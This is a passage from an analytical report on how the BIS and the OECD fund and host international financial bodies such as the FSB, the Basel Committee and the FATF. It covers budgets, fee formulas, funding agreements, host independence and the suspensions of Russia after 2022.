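The underlying cost rose much less than these figures did. The BIS also refunds tax on the pensions it pays, and the FSB's accounts include each year's change in the amount the BIS expects to owe. This amount rose by CHF 349,000 in 2024/25 and fell by CHF 703,000 in 2025/26. Together, the two items cost the FSB about CHF 900,000 in 2025/26, up from about CHF 802,000 the year before.

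Even the lower figure is large for a body with fewer than 40 staff, and it is hard to plan for because it depends on the nationalities of a few people. The rule is fair to the individual, but it makes an American more expensive to employ than an equally qualified candidate from elsewhere. A secretariat on a tight budget could be tempted to consider this when hiring, although there is no sign that the FSB has done so.

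### Offices and shared services

The FSB's address is the BIS headquarters at Centralbahnplatz 2 in Basel. The BIS provides it with office space, meeting facilities, equipment, information technology, accounting, human resources and general administration free of charge, and the FSB does not include their value in its accounts. Staff costs therefore make up 91% of the FSB's recorded spending, and that spending understates the full cost of running it. The BIS also hosts the Basel Committee's website as part of its own.

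The FATF has its offices at the OECD's headquarters in Paris, but its members pay for them. Its budget covers rent, computers, interpreters and an overhead charge to the OECD, so staff costs make up only about 74% of the 2025 total.

For bodies of this size, a host's services may be worth more than its office space. A secretariat of 38 people would otherwise need its own payroll, pension scheme, recruitment office and cybersecurity, most of them before it could hire its first employee. A host already has these, and extending them to a few dozen more people costs it relatively little.

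Dependence on the host's premises can also affect who takes part in meetings. Russia's central bank is still on the Basel Committee's list of members, but the BIS, as host, has suspended its access to all BIS services and meetings. The FATF's members, rather than its host, suspended Russia in February 2023. The Russian authorities in the FSB have themselves agreed to stay away from its meetings for the time being.

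### The Basel Process

The BIS supports the committees it hosts through what it calls the Basel Process. It argues that they cooperate better because they share a location, exchange information freely and can consult the bank's economists. Besides the Basel Committee and the FSB, the BIS houses the Committee on the Global Financial System, which watches for stress in financial markets, and the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures, which sets standards for payment and settlement systems.

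Two secretariats in the same building can compare drafts early and find contradictions before their members commit to a position. For example, the FSB's annual list of banks that need extra capital uses a scoring method that the Basel Committee designed. If the two bodies misunderstood each other, a bank could face the wrong capital requirement. In 2009, the Basel Committee and the International Association of Deposit Insurers, which the BIS also hosted, published joint principles for protecting bank customers' savings.

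These examples are consistent with the BIS's claim, but they do not show that the shared building made the difference. The committee on payments wrote its best-known standards, the long and technical 2012 principles for financial market infrastructures, jointly with the International Organization of Securities Commissions, although that organisation is based in Madrid.

Overlapping membership may explain more. In the FSB's plenary in March 2026, Fabio Panetta, the governor of the Bank of Italy, represented both the bank and the committee on payments, and Chang Yong Rhee represented both the Bank of Korea and the Committee on the Global Financial System. Pablo Hernández de Cos chaired the Basel Committee from 2019 to 2024 and now runs the BIS, which he represents in the FSB. Officials like these would know what the other committees were doing even if each committee met in a different city.

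The members do not always meet in Basel. In 2025/26 the FSB's plenary met four times: twice online, once in Madrid and once in Riyadh. If sharing a building helps, it probably helps the secretariats most, since their staff work there every day.

The FATF's experience in Paris suggests the same conclusion. It published a study with the OECD on how criminals misuse schemes that sell citizenship or residence to investors. But it wrote its report on online fraud with Interpol, which is based in Lyon, and the Egmont Group, a network of national financial intelligence units with its secretariat in Canada.

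## How the BIS pays for its hosted bodies

The BIS uses part of its banking income to pay for the secretariats of the Basel Committee and the FSB, which are in its building. About 200 central banks, monetary authorities and international organisations keep part of their reserves at the BIS, which invests the money and keeps a margin. No parliament votes on the spending each year.

### From deposits to profit

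Central banks hold foreign currency reserves so that they can, for example, support their own currencies in a crisis. They want this money to be safe, earn some interest and be available at short notice. The BIS offers accounts and tradable investments that meet these needs, at rates close to those on government bonds. According to the BIS's *Annual Report 2025/26* (2026), currency deposits stood at SDR 380 billion at the end of March 2026, or about $517 billion at that day's exchange rate. Customers had also deposited gold worth SDR 48 billion. The BIS's *Financial statements* web page gives a combined total of SDR 428 billion.

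The BIS keeps its books in special drawing rights (SDRs) but pays most of its costs in Swiss francs. One SDR is a basket with fixed amounts of five currencies: about 0.58 US dollars, 0.37 euros, 1.10 Chinese renminbi, 13.5 Japanese yen and 0.08 British pounds. It was worth an average of CHF 1.09 or $1.36 over 2025/26.

The BIS invests the deposits in government securities, short-term loans backed by collateral and similar assets, which earn slightly more than it pays the depositors. In 2025/26 it earned SDR 870 million on currency deposits that averaged SDR 363 billion, a margin of about 0.24%. The BIS therefore earned about SDR 2.4 million for every SDR 1 billion that a central bank kept on deposit.

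The bank's own capital is its other main source of income. This capital, about SDR 33 billion, consists of what the shareholders paid in and the profits the BIS has retained. About a third is in gold and the rest in bonds and similar investments. The capital produced SDR 587 million in 2025/26, and smaller lines of business, such as managing investments for central banks, added SDR 23 million. Total income was SDR 1,480 million. After operating expenses of SDR 462 million, the net profit was SDR 1,018 million, or about CHF 1.1 billion.

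The BIS also reported a much larger "total comprehensive income" of SDR 4.7 billion. Most of it came from a 45% rise in the price of gold that the bank still owns. The bank would have to sell the gold to spend that gain, so net profit is a better guide to what it can afford.

The FSB costs the BIS very little by comparison. The BIS contributed CHF 14.9 million (about SDR 13.6 million) in 2025/26, or about five days of net profit. Paid to shareholders instead, this sum could have added about SDR 24 to a dividend of SDR 390 per share.

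The public still bears some of the cost, because most of the central banks that own the BIS pass their profits to their governments. If the BIS pays a smaller dividend or a lower interest rate on deposits, national budgets eventually receive slightly less. Governments don't have to vote to give up this money, so it is far more dependable for the FSB than an annual grant from 25 finance ministries would be.

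### Who approves the spending

BIS management drafts a budget every year, and the bank's board of directors approves it. The budget has three parts: the bank's own spending, the planned extension of its headquarters, and "direct contributions" to three hosted associations. The associations are the FSB, the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) and the International Association of Deposit Insurers (IADI).

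The FSB's Standing Committee on Budget and Resources reviews the secretariat's needs, and the plenary approves the budget. The FSB then sends the BIS a proposal, which has to fit within a five-year budget framework.

A fairly small group of central banks provides much of the BIS's money, approves how the BIS spends it and takes part in the FSB's decisions. As of April 2026 the BIS board had 18 members, all senior central bankers, and 12 of them also sat in the FSB's plenary. They included Andrew Bailey, the FSB's chair, and Martin Schlegel, the head of the Swiss National Bank, who chairs the FSB's budget committee and also votes on the BIS budget that funds the FSB. The central banks on the board, together with institutions connected to them, also held half of the BIS's currency deposits.

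This overlap makes a sudden refusal to pay unlikely, since most board members would be cutting off funding to a body they belong to. It also leaves the funding decision entirely to central bankers. Finance ministries and securities regulators help approve the FSB's budget in the plenary, but they have no seats on the BIS board. They also pay nothing towards the budget, so they have less reason to question it.

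### The FSB's accounts

The BIS pays the FSB secretariat's salaries and bills directly, and the FSB itself receives no cash. The FSB records the value of these payments as both a contribution and an expense, so the two totals are always equal and the FSB cannot save money in one year to spend in the next. The table combines figures from the FSB's accounts for 2025/26 and the year before.

| CHF thousand | 2023/24 | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
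|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Salaries and allowances | 8,864 | 10,568 | 11,385 |
| Pension charges | 2,300 | 2,932 | 1,794 |
| Health and accident insurance | 431 | 472 | 484 |
| Other staff costs | 346 | 422 | 143 |
| Staff travel | 515 | 682 | 641 |
| Meetings, IT specialists and other | 476 | 545 | 741 |
| Audit fee | 23 | 21 | 23 |
| **Total** | **12,955** | **15,642** | **15,211** |
| Contributed by the BIS | 12,232 | 15,018 | 14,932 |
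| Contributed by other organisations | 723 | 624 | 279 |

Salaries and allowances make up three quarters of the total. The cost of American taxes probably accounts for most of the large changes in salaries and pensions between the last two years. The earlier jump came from a rise in the average number of staff, from 35.6 to 40 in 2024/25.

The BIS contributed 98% of the total in 2025/26. The remaining CHF 279,000 came from the IMF and the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, mainly for staff on loan. Part of this sum may be an estimate, because when the FSB does not know what a loaned staff member costs, it uses the average for someone in a similar job.

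The FSB's accounts leave out the offices and services that the BIS provides for free. They also leave out the time of the FSB's unpaid chair, which is in practice a contribution from the Bank of England. They do include CHF 100,100 for the increase in holiday that staff had earned but not taken.

In 2025/26, the BIS's recorded contribution to the FSB was about 3% of the BIS's operating expenses, which were equivalent to about CHF 506 million. The contribution fell that year from CHF 15.0 million to CHF 14.9 million. But it rose by between 6% and 7% in SDRs, the BIS's unit of account, because the franc strengthened against the SDR.

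### The agreement of January 2013

The FSB and the BIS signed a funding agreement on 28 January 2013 that formalised the BIS's support for the FSB secretariat, according to the FSB press release *Meeting of the Financial Stability Board in Zürich on 28 January* (2013). Each term lasts five years, and the agreement renews automatically for another five unless one side gives notice at least a year before the term ends. The first term ran to January 2018 and the second to January 2023. On 16 September 2021, about four months before the deadline for notice, the BIS board agreed to a third term, which runs to January 2028.

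Either side would therefore have to give notice by January 2027 to end the agreement when this term expires. The FSB reported no further extension in its accounts of September 2026, and by early December neither institution appeared to have announced a renewal or a termination. The agreement renews without any announcement, so if neither side gives notice by the deadline, the next term will run to January 2033.

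Five years of security is long for public funding, since most governments budget for one year at a time. But if the BIS gave notice on the last possible day, the FSB would have twelve months to find about CHF 15 million a year, new offices and a new employer for almost all its staff. The BIS could also offer less money without ending the agreement, because the five-year framework sets only a general limit and the FSB still has to propose a budget every year.

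### The search for other money

The FSB has long recognised that it depends on one payer, the BIS. It says one of its budget committee's standing tasks is to find options for "independent raising of resources" over the medium term, to supplement the money the BIS provides.

The accounts show no income from such a source. The FSB has become more dependent on the BIS, whose share of recorded contributions rose from 94% in 2023/24 to 96% in 2024/25 and 98% in 2025/26. Over those two years, the value of other organisations' contributions fell by more than half, as the average number of people they lent dropped from 3.0 to 1.2. The European Union's Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks, was listed as a lender in 2024/25 but not in 2025/26.

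The alternative is a membership fee. The FSB's 2025/26 costs, split evenly among its 70 member institutions, would come to about CHF 217,000 each. That is a small sum for the US Treasury, but many finance ministries would need to justify it in their annual budgets. Members would also have to agree whether Argentina should pay as much as Germany, and they have little incentive to introduce a fee while the BIS pays.

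A fee could also make the FSB dependent on members that pay a large share, since they could threaten to withhold it. Donations from banks would be worse, because the FSB decides which banks to list as needing extra capital. The committee may have found that every available option was less reliable than the BIS. Even so, a modest fee would give the FSB some income while it looked for a new host.

### Insurance supervisors and deposit insurers

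The IAIS and the IADI also have their secretariats at the BIS, but they charge their members annual fees. The IAIS sets standards for supervising insurance companies, and the IADI sets standards for deposit insurance. Like the FSB, each has its own legal identity and a separate support agreement with the BIS.

The BIS reports direct contributions of CHF 17.7 million to the three associations together, without a breakdown. If the CHF 14.9 million in the FSB's accounts all comes from these contributions, the other two share about CHF 2.8 million. The true figure may differ a little, for example because the FSB counts the cost of graduate trainees whom the BIS seems to record under its own staff.

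The IAIS and the IADI cannot run on the BIS's direct contribution alone. In March 2026 the BIS was the legal employer of 85 people in the secretariats of the FSB, the IAIS and the IADI. About 37 of them worked for the FSB, which leaves about 48 for the other two. At the FSB's average staff cost of roughly CHF 363,000, those 48 would cost more than CHF 17 million a year, about six times what the BIS appears to contribute directly. Fees presumably pay for most of the difference.

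The BIS can therefore employ a secretariat without being its main funder. The members get BIS contracts and pensions for their staff and office space near the other standard-setters. Because they also pay fees, they would lose less if the BIS reduced its support.

This model suits some members better than others. The IADI has 107 deposit insurers as members, and many of them are funded by premiums from banks. Insurance supervisors often charge the firms they supervise. These agencies can pay a fee from their own income, whereas a finance ministry has to take it from the state budget. A central bank could also pay easily, but as a shareholder and customer of the BIS it already contributes indirectly to the FSB.

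A body funded by its members' fees has a financial reason to admit more members, which may help its standards spread. It may also be reluctant to criticise a member that could leave. The FSB does not have this problem because it would lose no money if a member withdrew.

### The cost of the Basel Committee

The BIS publishes much less about what it spends on the Basel Committee. Its organisation chart includes the Committee's secretariat, but it makes direct contributions only to the three associations. The Committee's costs are presumably part of the BIS's own administrative expenses, which were CHF 436 million in 2025/26. Staff and management account for CHF 305 million of this, and the BIS does not break the figure down by department or committee.

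The difference follows from their legal status. The FSB's articles require its plenary to approve audited accounts, whereas the Basel Committee has no legal personality and so no accounts of its own to audit. The Committee can also change its size or its work without the change showing in a published budget.

At the FSB's average cost per employee, ten staff would cost about CHF 3.6 million a year. If the Basel Committee's secretariat were half the size of the FSB's, its staff would cost the BIS about CHF 7 million a year, or less if home institutions kept paying some of those on secondment. The BIS could easily afford either amount.

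It is also unclear what a full figure should include. Officials employed and paid by the member authorities do much of the Committee's work. The BIS runs a training and policy unit, the Financial Stability Institute, which helps supervisors apply global standards. Almost 11,000 people at 290 institutions subscribed to its online courses in March 2026. The institute serves insurance supervisors as well as bank supervisors, so only part of its cost belongs to the Basel standards. But without it, the Committee would have to rely more on its members or on other organisations to teach supervisors how the rules work.

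### How secure the money is

The most obvious danger is that the host loses money, but the BIS has a wide margin of safety. In 2025/26, its income could have fallen by two thirds before the bank made a loss. The return on its own capital, SDR 587 million, would have covered all its operating expenses even if the deposits had earned nothing. The two previous years were also profitable, with net profits of SDR 832 million in 2023/24 and SDR 844 million in 2024/25.

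These profits would fall if interest rates stayed low for a long time or if depositors moved their money elsewhere. But the BIS has SDR 32.8 billion of shareholders' equity to absorb losses, and the hosted bodies are a small part of its spending. In a bad year, the BIS would come under pressure to cut its dividend long before it was unable to pay the FSB's staff.

A change of priorities is more plausible. Pablo Hernández de Cos took over as general manager in July 2025, and the BIS has since adopted a strategy that runs to 2030. In the foreword to the annual report, the BIS describes its aim as "solidifying" its position after a "significant expansion" of its activities, with "careful stewardship of resources". The strategy's four areas of focus are economic analysis, knowledge-sharing among central banks, innovation and banking services, and none mentions the hosted associations by name.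 The BIS also wants to build a second office tower in Basel, but its board has not yet decided whether to go ahead.

So far the effect on the hosted associations has been small. Direct contributions were CHF 17.7 million in 2025/26, compared with CHF 17.8 million the year before, while the BIS's own administrative expenses rose by about 3%. One flat year doesn't show that the BIS is pulling back its support, but if contributions stayed flat year after year, the FSB would have to cut staff, because it has little else to cut and no reserves.

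Outsiders would also find it hard to tell how much the support had changed. The BIS could cut back on meeting rooms or computer services without changing any figure in the FSB's accounts, and neither institution puts a price on these services. The BIS spent about CHF 125 million on buildings, information technology and depreciation (the annual loss in value of its buildings and equipment) in 2025/26. Dividing this equally among its workforce of 1,200 and the 85 people in the three secretariats gives a crude estimate of about CHF 97,000 per person, or CHF 3.7 million for the FSB.

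That estimate may be too high, because the bank's trading systems probably account for much of the technology bill, or too low, because it leaves out accounting, recruitment and legal advice. If it is roughly right, the FSB costs about CHF 19 million a year, a quarter more than its accounts show. A new body that based its budget on the published CHF 15.2 million would run short unless its host provided the rest for free.

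## How members pay for the FATF through the OECD

The OECD gives the FATF much the same services that the BIS gives the FSB, but it charges for them. FATF members pay into a budget that is separate from the OECD's own. The OECD uses this money to pay the FATF's staff and suppliers, and takes a fee for administration. According to the FATF's *Annual Report 2023-2024*, the whole budget comes from membership fees and voluntary contributions by some members.

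This arrangement probably exists partly because the two organisations have different members. Poland and Chile belong to the OECD but not to the FATF, while China and India belong to the FATF but not to the OECD. If the OECD paid for the FATF out of its general budget, Polish taxpayers would help fund a body Poland does not belong to, and China would get the secretariat's services without paying. The BIS has less of this problem because it spends its own earnings rather than members' fees.

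### The fee formula

Paragraph 47 of the FATF's *Mandate* (2019) explains how members share the cost. The plenary decides what each one pays, using the method the OECD applies to Part I of its own budget, which all OECD countries fund. Every member pays the same base fee, and these base fees add up to a fixed percentage of all fees. Each member then pays a further amount that depends on the size of its economy:

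fee = (b × T ÷ n) + ((1 − b) × T × s)

Here T is the total fees members pay, n is the number of members, b is the percentage of T they split equally, and s is the member's share on the OECD's scale.

The mandate does not give a value for b, so the example below assumes one. In this example, fees total €9.5 million, members split 30% of this equally, and two imaginary members have shares of 20% and 0.2% on the scale. The example also assumes that all 40 members pay, although the FATF has suspended Russia.

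| Assumed example | Large member | Small member |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share on the scale | 20% | 0.2% |
| Equal base fee | €71,250 | €71,250 |
| Amount based on the economy | €1,330,000 | €13,300 |
| **Total fee** | **€1,401,250** | **€84,550** |
| Share of all fees | 14.8% | 0.9% |

The large member has 100 times the small member's share on the scale but pays only about 17 times as much. The result depends heavily on b, the percentage that members split equally. If b were only 10%, the small member's fee would fall to €40,850 and the large member's would rise to about €1.73 million.

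A high base fee burdens a small finance ministry, which in this example pays more than four times its share on the scale. But small members have the same say in the plenary as large ones, and evaluating a small country's laws is not 100 times cheaper than evaluating a large country's. Since the plenary decides by consensus, neither small nor large members can change the split without the other group's agreement.

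If a member stopped paying, the others would have little chance of recovering the money in court, because the mandate is not legally binding. They would have to rely on pressure in the plenary and on the ministers' 2019 pledge that all members would "contribute fully and fairly" to the FATF's funding.

### What the budget pays for

The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from the FATF's annual report, and those for 2025 from Gómez Muñoz's summary of the following year's report.

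| € | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Staff | 9,845,075 | 10,451,713 | 11,364,000 |
| Travel | 1,317,960 | 1,044,100 | 1,086,000 |
| Operating costs, including rent | 992,641 | 724,016 | 839,700 |
| OECD overhead charge | 979,600 | 944,000 | 956,300 |
| Meetings, translation and interpretation | 431,480 | 540,553 | 527,000 |
| Information technology | 590,845 | 628,291 | 672,000 |
| **Total** | **14,076,599** | **14,331,674** | **15,445,000** |

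The table's total for 2025 is the sum of that year's lines. The totals for 2023 and 2024 are the FATF's published figures, which are lower than the sum of the lines by €81,002 in 2023 and €999 in 2024.

Staff costs were 73% of the 2024 budget, or about €154,000 for each of the 68 people working in the secretariat in the middle of that year. This is less than half the FSB's average, so the FATF can employ a much larger secretariat on a budget of similar size. Higher pay in Switzerland probably explains much of the difference.

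The OECD's overhead charge was 6.6% of the FATF's 2024 budget. It does not include rent, which is part of operating costs. The charge does not seem to be a fixed percentage of the whole budget, because it fell from 7.0% in 2023 to 6.2% in 2025. Between 2024 and 2025, the budget grew by almost 8% and the charge by only 1.3%.

Travel is the second-largest item. The secretariat's staff made 230 trips in the year to June 2024, 74 of them to support evaluations of countries. The evaluations also depend on experts whom national governments provide. Those governments presumably keep paying the experts' salaries, in which case the FATF's budget, like the FSB's accounts, understates the full cost of its work.

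The FATF charges its members fees, so it has to justify its costs to them. Under the heading "Value for money", its annual report compares its budget of about $15 million with those of four other organisations, including the OECD and Interpol, whose budgets range from $122 million to $499 million. The comparison flatters the FATF, since the other organisations do many other things, but it gives a finance ministry an argument for paying.

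### Voluntary contributions and the promise of 2024

Voluntary contributions made up 34% of the FATF's budget, according to the 2023/24 report, and members gave them for specific projects. That share of the 2024 budget is about €4.9 million, which leaves about €9.5 million in fees. The fees alone would therefore have fallen about €1 million short of staff costs, before any spending on rent, travel or computers.

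Such contributions let a government that cares about virtual assets, for example, pay for work on them without first persuading 39 others to raise their fees. But donors then influence which projects go ahead, and the secretariat has to hire people with money that may run out when a project ends.

Ministers tried to reduce this dependence in April 2024. In the *Declaration of the Ministers of the Financial Action Task Force* (2024), they committed to "increase our core funding", meaning members' fees, and promised adequate resources for a new round of country evaluations. They set no amount or deadline and continued to welcome voluntary contributions. T. Raja Kumar, then the FATF's president, wrote in the annual report that the commitment had put the FATF on "a far stronger financial footing".

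The budget grew by about €1.1 million in 2025, but this does not show that members kept the promise. If voluntary contributions had stayed at €4.9 million, fees would have had to rise by about 12%, and the voluntary share would have fallen to under 32%. If fees had stayed the same, voluntary contributions would have had to cover the whole increase, and their share would have risen to almost 39%. Gómez Muñoz's summary lists only what the money was for, so it does not show how the increase was funded.

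The FATF's budget was also growing before the promise. AML Intelligence's trade-press article *FATF grows its budget by €1M to €12.9M last year* describes an increase, apparently in 2022. Salaries accounted for most of that increase, as they did for the one in 2025.

Ministers discussed the subject again in Washington in April 2026. *Declaración Ministerial del GAFI* (Gómez Muñoz, 2026) lists a sustainable budget and the efficient use of resources among their aims for 2026–2028. The FATF's own announcement of the meeting does not mention core funding. There is no public confirmation that the ministers kept their promise, and they will not meet again until 2028. The repeated aim does not prove that they broke it, since ministers may repeat such aims routinely.

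### An itemised bill from the OECD

The FATF's published budget does not show how the OECD calculates its charges. The International Forum on TOSSD, a smaller hosted body, has published more detail. It maintains a statistical standard for measuring "total official support for sustainable development", which covers aid and other public support for developing countries. The OECD agreed in a December 2023 memorandum to host the forum's secretariat, and the forum began work in 2024.

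The International Forum on TOSSD's *Budget and Work Plan for 2025 and 2026* (2024) lists these planned costs for 2025:

| Item | € |
|---|---:|
| Staff (84 months of work, or seven full-time posts) | 985,052 |
| OECD per-person charge | 130,065 |
| OECD administration charge (6.48%) | 84,245 |
| Staff travel | 52,600 |
| Interns | 19,350 |
| Mobile workspaces, office software and interns' IT | 18,773 |
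| Outside expertise | 10,000 |
| **Total** | **1,300,084** |

The OECD's two charges came to €214,310, or 16.5% of the total. The per-person charge works out at about €1,548 a month for each member of staff. The forum does not explain what this covers, but it presumably pays for office space and central services such as payroll. The administration charge is 6.48% of the total, including the charge itself, so it adds about 6.9% to the other costs.

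The forum would pay a per-person charge of €18,600 and an administration charge of about €11,000 for a new employee at its average staff cost of about €141,000 a year. It would need to raise about €170,000 in total to fill the post.

The FATF seems to pay similar amounts. Its overhead charge, operating costs and information technology made up 16% of its 2024 budget, although some of that money may have gone to suppliers other than the OECD.

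The forum's two charges come to about €31,000 a year per staff member, less than a third of the crude estimate of CHF 97,000 for the BIS's free services. Either that estimate is too high or the OECD charges less than its services cost.

The forum had no compulsory fees and relied on voluntary contributions from Brazil, Canada, the European Union, France, the Islamic Development Bank, Portugal, Spain and the United States. In April 2024 it had enough money for 2025 but was €593,371 short of the €1,584,802 it needed for 2026. It hoped to get the rest from Norway, Peru and two development banks, and warned that its work in 2026 was "fully dependent" on securing the money before the end of 2025.

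Fundraising also took up staff time. The forum assigned 29% of its 2025 budget to promotion, which included travel to raise funds and recruit members. Its secretariat of seven can do little else while looking for donors. The forum thought it needed about €2.2 million a year to make full use of its data.

### The OECD's budget cycle and categories

A body hosted by the OECD also has to fit its plans into the OECD's two-year Programme of Work and Budget. For 2025–26, the TOSSD forum therefore prepared a detailed plan for its own steering group and a short summary for the OECD's Budget Committee.

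The OECD's calendar required the forum to approve the summary by 10 May 2024, but its steering group would not meet until 22 May. An interim governing body therefore handled the summary in writing, on the basis that it would pass unless someone objected. The steering group approved the detailed plan on 23 May, after the forum had already committed itself to an outline of its work up to December 2026. A United Nations conference in 2025 could still change what data the forum's users needed.

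The forum also had to describe its work in the OECD's terms. The programme listed it under "Contribute to the Development of Non-Member Economies", separately from the OECD department that works on development aid. Each of its four main functions became an "intermediate output result", and every planned product needed an OECD label. For example, the annual meeting of all members counted as "policy dialogue", and updated instructions for reporting data counted as "data for analysis". Progress reports would use the same labels.

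This was extra work for a secretariat of seven, but it probably had little effect on what the forum did. The forum chose its own products, and the OECD needed only a broad outline "for administrative purposes". The deadlines were more of a constraint than the labels, because a hosted body that misses them may have no approved budget when the new period starts.

It is less clear how closely the FATF has to follow the same procedure. Its own plenary approves its budget, and the mandate describes the OECD only as the body through which the FATF receives its secretariat and other services. The FATF would at least need to give the OECD its figures in a form the OECD can process.

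### Cutting the money

The BIS and OECD funding methods expose a hosted body to different risks. The table separates the FATF's fees from its voluntary contributions because members can withdraw voluntary contributions much more easily.

| | FSB: money from the BIS | FATF: membership fees | FATF: voluntary contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can cut it? | The BIS board | The plenary, by consensus, or a member that refuses to pay its share | Each donor |
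| How fast? | In the next annual budget, or completely at the end of a five-year term with a year's notice | In the next budget, or as soon as a member withholds its fee | When a grant ends |
| Who would notice? | Readers of the FSB's accounts, but not if the BIS cut free services | All the other members | The secretariat first, and outsiders only if the FATF publishes the share |

The FSB's funding is more secure from year to year than the FATF's, but almost all of it comes from the BIS. The FATF would lose a much smaller share of its income if one member stopped paying. In the assumed example, it would lose €1.4 million if the large member left, which is about a tenth of the 2024 budget and enough to employ nine people. The other 39 members could replace the money by paying an average of about €36,000 more each. If the small member left, the FATF would lose enough to fund about half a post.

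Fees are harder to increase than to maintain, because one government can block a larger budget. This may be why the FATF relies on voluntary contributions for a third of its money. Donors could withdraw these contributions without a plenary decision, and several could do so at about the same time, for example after cuts to national budgets.

The OECD does not fund the FATF, but its overhead charge affects how much the FATF has left for its work. If the OECD raised the charge by one percentage point of the 2025 budget, the FATF would have to find about €154,000 more, roughly the cost of one employee. Members would see the increase in the next budget and could object to it.

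## How much influence the host has

The BIS and the OECD employ the staff of the bodies they host and own or run the offices those bodies use. The BIS also pays most of the bills of the bodies it hosts. Either host could use this position to influence what a body decides. Such influence is hard to observe because a host would be more likely to ask for a rule change in a private conversation than in a public letter. But the rules on who decides what are public, and several disputes since 2022 have put hosts and members under visible pressure.

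### Four tests of independence

A hosted body is independent of its host to the extent that it can make decisions without the host's agreement. Four questions test this:

- **Who appoints the leadership?** A host that chooses the chair or the head of the secretariat can pick someone who shares its views.
- **Who sets the budget?** A host that controls the money can starve work it dislikes.
- **Who sets the agenda?** A host that decides which subjects come up can keep a standard from ever reaching a draft.
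- **Who can end the arrangement?** A host that can leave easily can threaten to do so, and a hosted body that can leave easily has less to fear from the threat.

Two theories explain why these questions matter. The first is resource dependence theory, which Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). They argued that an organisation tends to comply with whoever controls the resources it needs to survive. The pressure is greatest when the resource is vital, the supplier is free to withhold it and nobody else can provide it. The BIS's money is vital to the FSB and would be hard to replace, but the five-year funding agreement limits the BIS's freedom to withhold it.

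Pfeffer and Salancik also described a common defence, which is to give the supplier's people seats on the organisation's own governing bodies. Similarly, the BIS and most of the central bankers on its board have seats in the FSB's plenary.

Principal-agent theory, which comes from economics, describes what happens when a principal, such as an employer or a group of governments, gives a task to an agent. The agent works on the task every day and soon knows more about it than the principal does, and can use this advantage to pursue other aims. Principals therefore choose their agents carefully, check their work and keep control of pay and dismissal. With a hosted secretariat, these controls are divided between the members, who choose the head and give the instructions, and the host, which issues the contracts and handles discipline. The theory predicts that staff will try to satisfy both.

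Political scientists have also tried to measure independence by coding organisations' rules. In *Delegation and Pooling in International Organizations* (2015), Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks did this for 72 organisations. For decisions such as admitting a member, drawing up the budget and making policy, they recorded whether governments had given a role to a secretariat or another body outside their direct control. They found that governments delegated more in organisations with many members and a wide range of policies. This pattern suggests that the members of a small body with a narrow task, such as the Basel Committee, would delegate little to its secretariat.

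Hooghe and Marks measured independence from member governments, not from a host. A secretariat with wide powers under its own rules could still lose its offices if its host decided to stop providing them.

### Scoring the three bodies

The table gives each body's score on the four questions. For each question, a body gets two points if it or its members decide without any special role for the host, one point if the host shares in the decision or has an equal right to make it, and none if the host decides alone.

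| | Basel Committee | FSB | FATF |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Leadership | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Budget | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Agenda | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ending the arrangement | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total (out of 8)** | **4** | **6** | **7** |

The group of governors and heads of supervision appoints the Basel Committee's chair for three years, renewable once, according to the Basel Committee. The Committee loses a point on leadership because the BIS helps to select its secretary general. The FSB and the FATF each have their leaders appointed by their own plenary. The BIS is a full member of the FSB and, like any other member, could block an appointment, because the FSB's articles allow a decision to pass only if nobody objects. The OECD is only an observer in the FATF. Under the FATF's mandate, observers may attend open sessions of the plenary but need the president's invitation to attend closed ones.

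The three bodies differ most in their budget scores. The BIS pays for the Basel Committee's secretariat out of its own budget. The FSB's plenary approves the FSB's budget, which the BIS then has to fund. The FATF's members approve and fund the FATF's budget themselves.

All three bodies control their own agendas. The FSB's plenary approves its work programme. In June 2026, FATF members approved the priorities of the incoming British presidency (FATF 2026). The Basel Committee takes direction from the governors and heads of supervision. Most of them lead central banks that own shares in the BIS, but the BIS's management has no formal say in the committee's agenda.

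Either the host or the hosted body can end each arrangement, but the three bodies are not equally protected if the host withdraws. The FSB would have at least a year's notice. The FATF's mandate names the OECD as the provider of its secretariat, but it also states that it creates no legal obligations, so it cannot bind the OECD to continue. The Basel Committee has no legal personality, so it could not enforce a hosting contract even if the BIS offered one.

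The scores are rough judgments and give every question the same weight. Someone who follows Pfeffer and Salancik would give the budget more. If it counted double, the Basel Committee would have 4 points out of 10, the FSB 7 and the FATF 9, so the order would stay the same. Formal rules can also understate a host's influence, for example when its economists wrote the paper under discussion, or overstate it when the host never uses its rights.

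### Russia after the invasion of Ukraine

Russia belonged to all three bodies when it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Both hosts acted against Russia within two weeks, so it is possible to compare what happened next in the three bodies.

| Institution | Date | Measure | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | 8 March 2022 | Suspended Russia from OECD bodies | OECD Council |
| BIS | 10 March 2022 | Suspended the Russian central bank from all services and meetings | BIS |
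| Basel Committee | 10 March 2022 | The central bank lost access but stayed on the list of members | BIS |
| FATF | 24 February 2023 | Suspended Russia's membership | FATF members |
| FSB | Not stated in its accounts | Russia stays away from meetings | Russian authorities, by agreement |

The BIS's suspension of the Russian central bank immediately stopped Russia from taking part in the Basel Committee, which meets as a guest of the BIS. A BIS spokesperson said the bank had lost access to "all BIS services, meetings and other BIS activities", according to Euronews' *BIS suspends Russia central bank from all services* (2022). In its list of members, the Committee explains Russia's exclusion by the BIS's suspension and mentions no decision of its own. Its consultative group still lists the central banks of both Russia and Ukraine.

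This is the clearest case of a host's decision changing who takes part in a hosted body, but whose wishes the BIS was carrying out is less clear. The spokesperson said that the bank was following international sanctions as applicable and would not let anyone use it to get around them. The National Bank of Ukraine had also asked the BIS to act, according to its *Bank for International Settlements Suspends russian central bank's Access to BIS Services*. The pressure therefore came from governments and at least one central bank, and many of the Committee's members probably welcomed the result. But some members' governments did not share the policy that the BIS applied to the Committee. The central banks of China, India and Brazil also sit on it, and those countries had not joined the Western sanctions.

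The OECD moved even faster. On 25 February 2022, the day after the invasion began, its Council formally ended Russia's application to join, which it had put on hold in 2014. The OECD also announced that it would close its Moscow office and stop inviting Russia to ministerial meetings (OECD, 2022). On 8 March the Council suspended Russia and Belarus from OECD bodies (OECD, 2022), including technical groups such as the Competition Committee and its subsidiary bodies (Lithuanian Competition Council, 2022).

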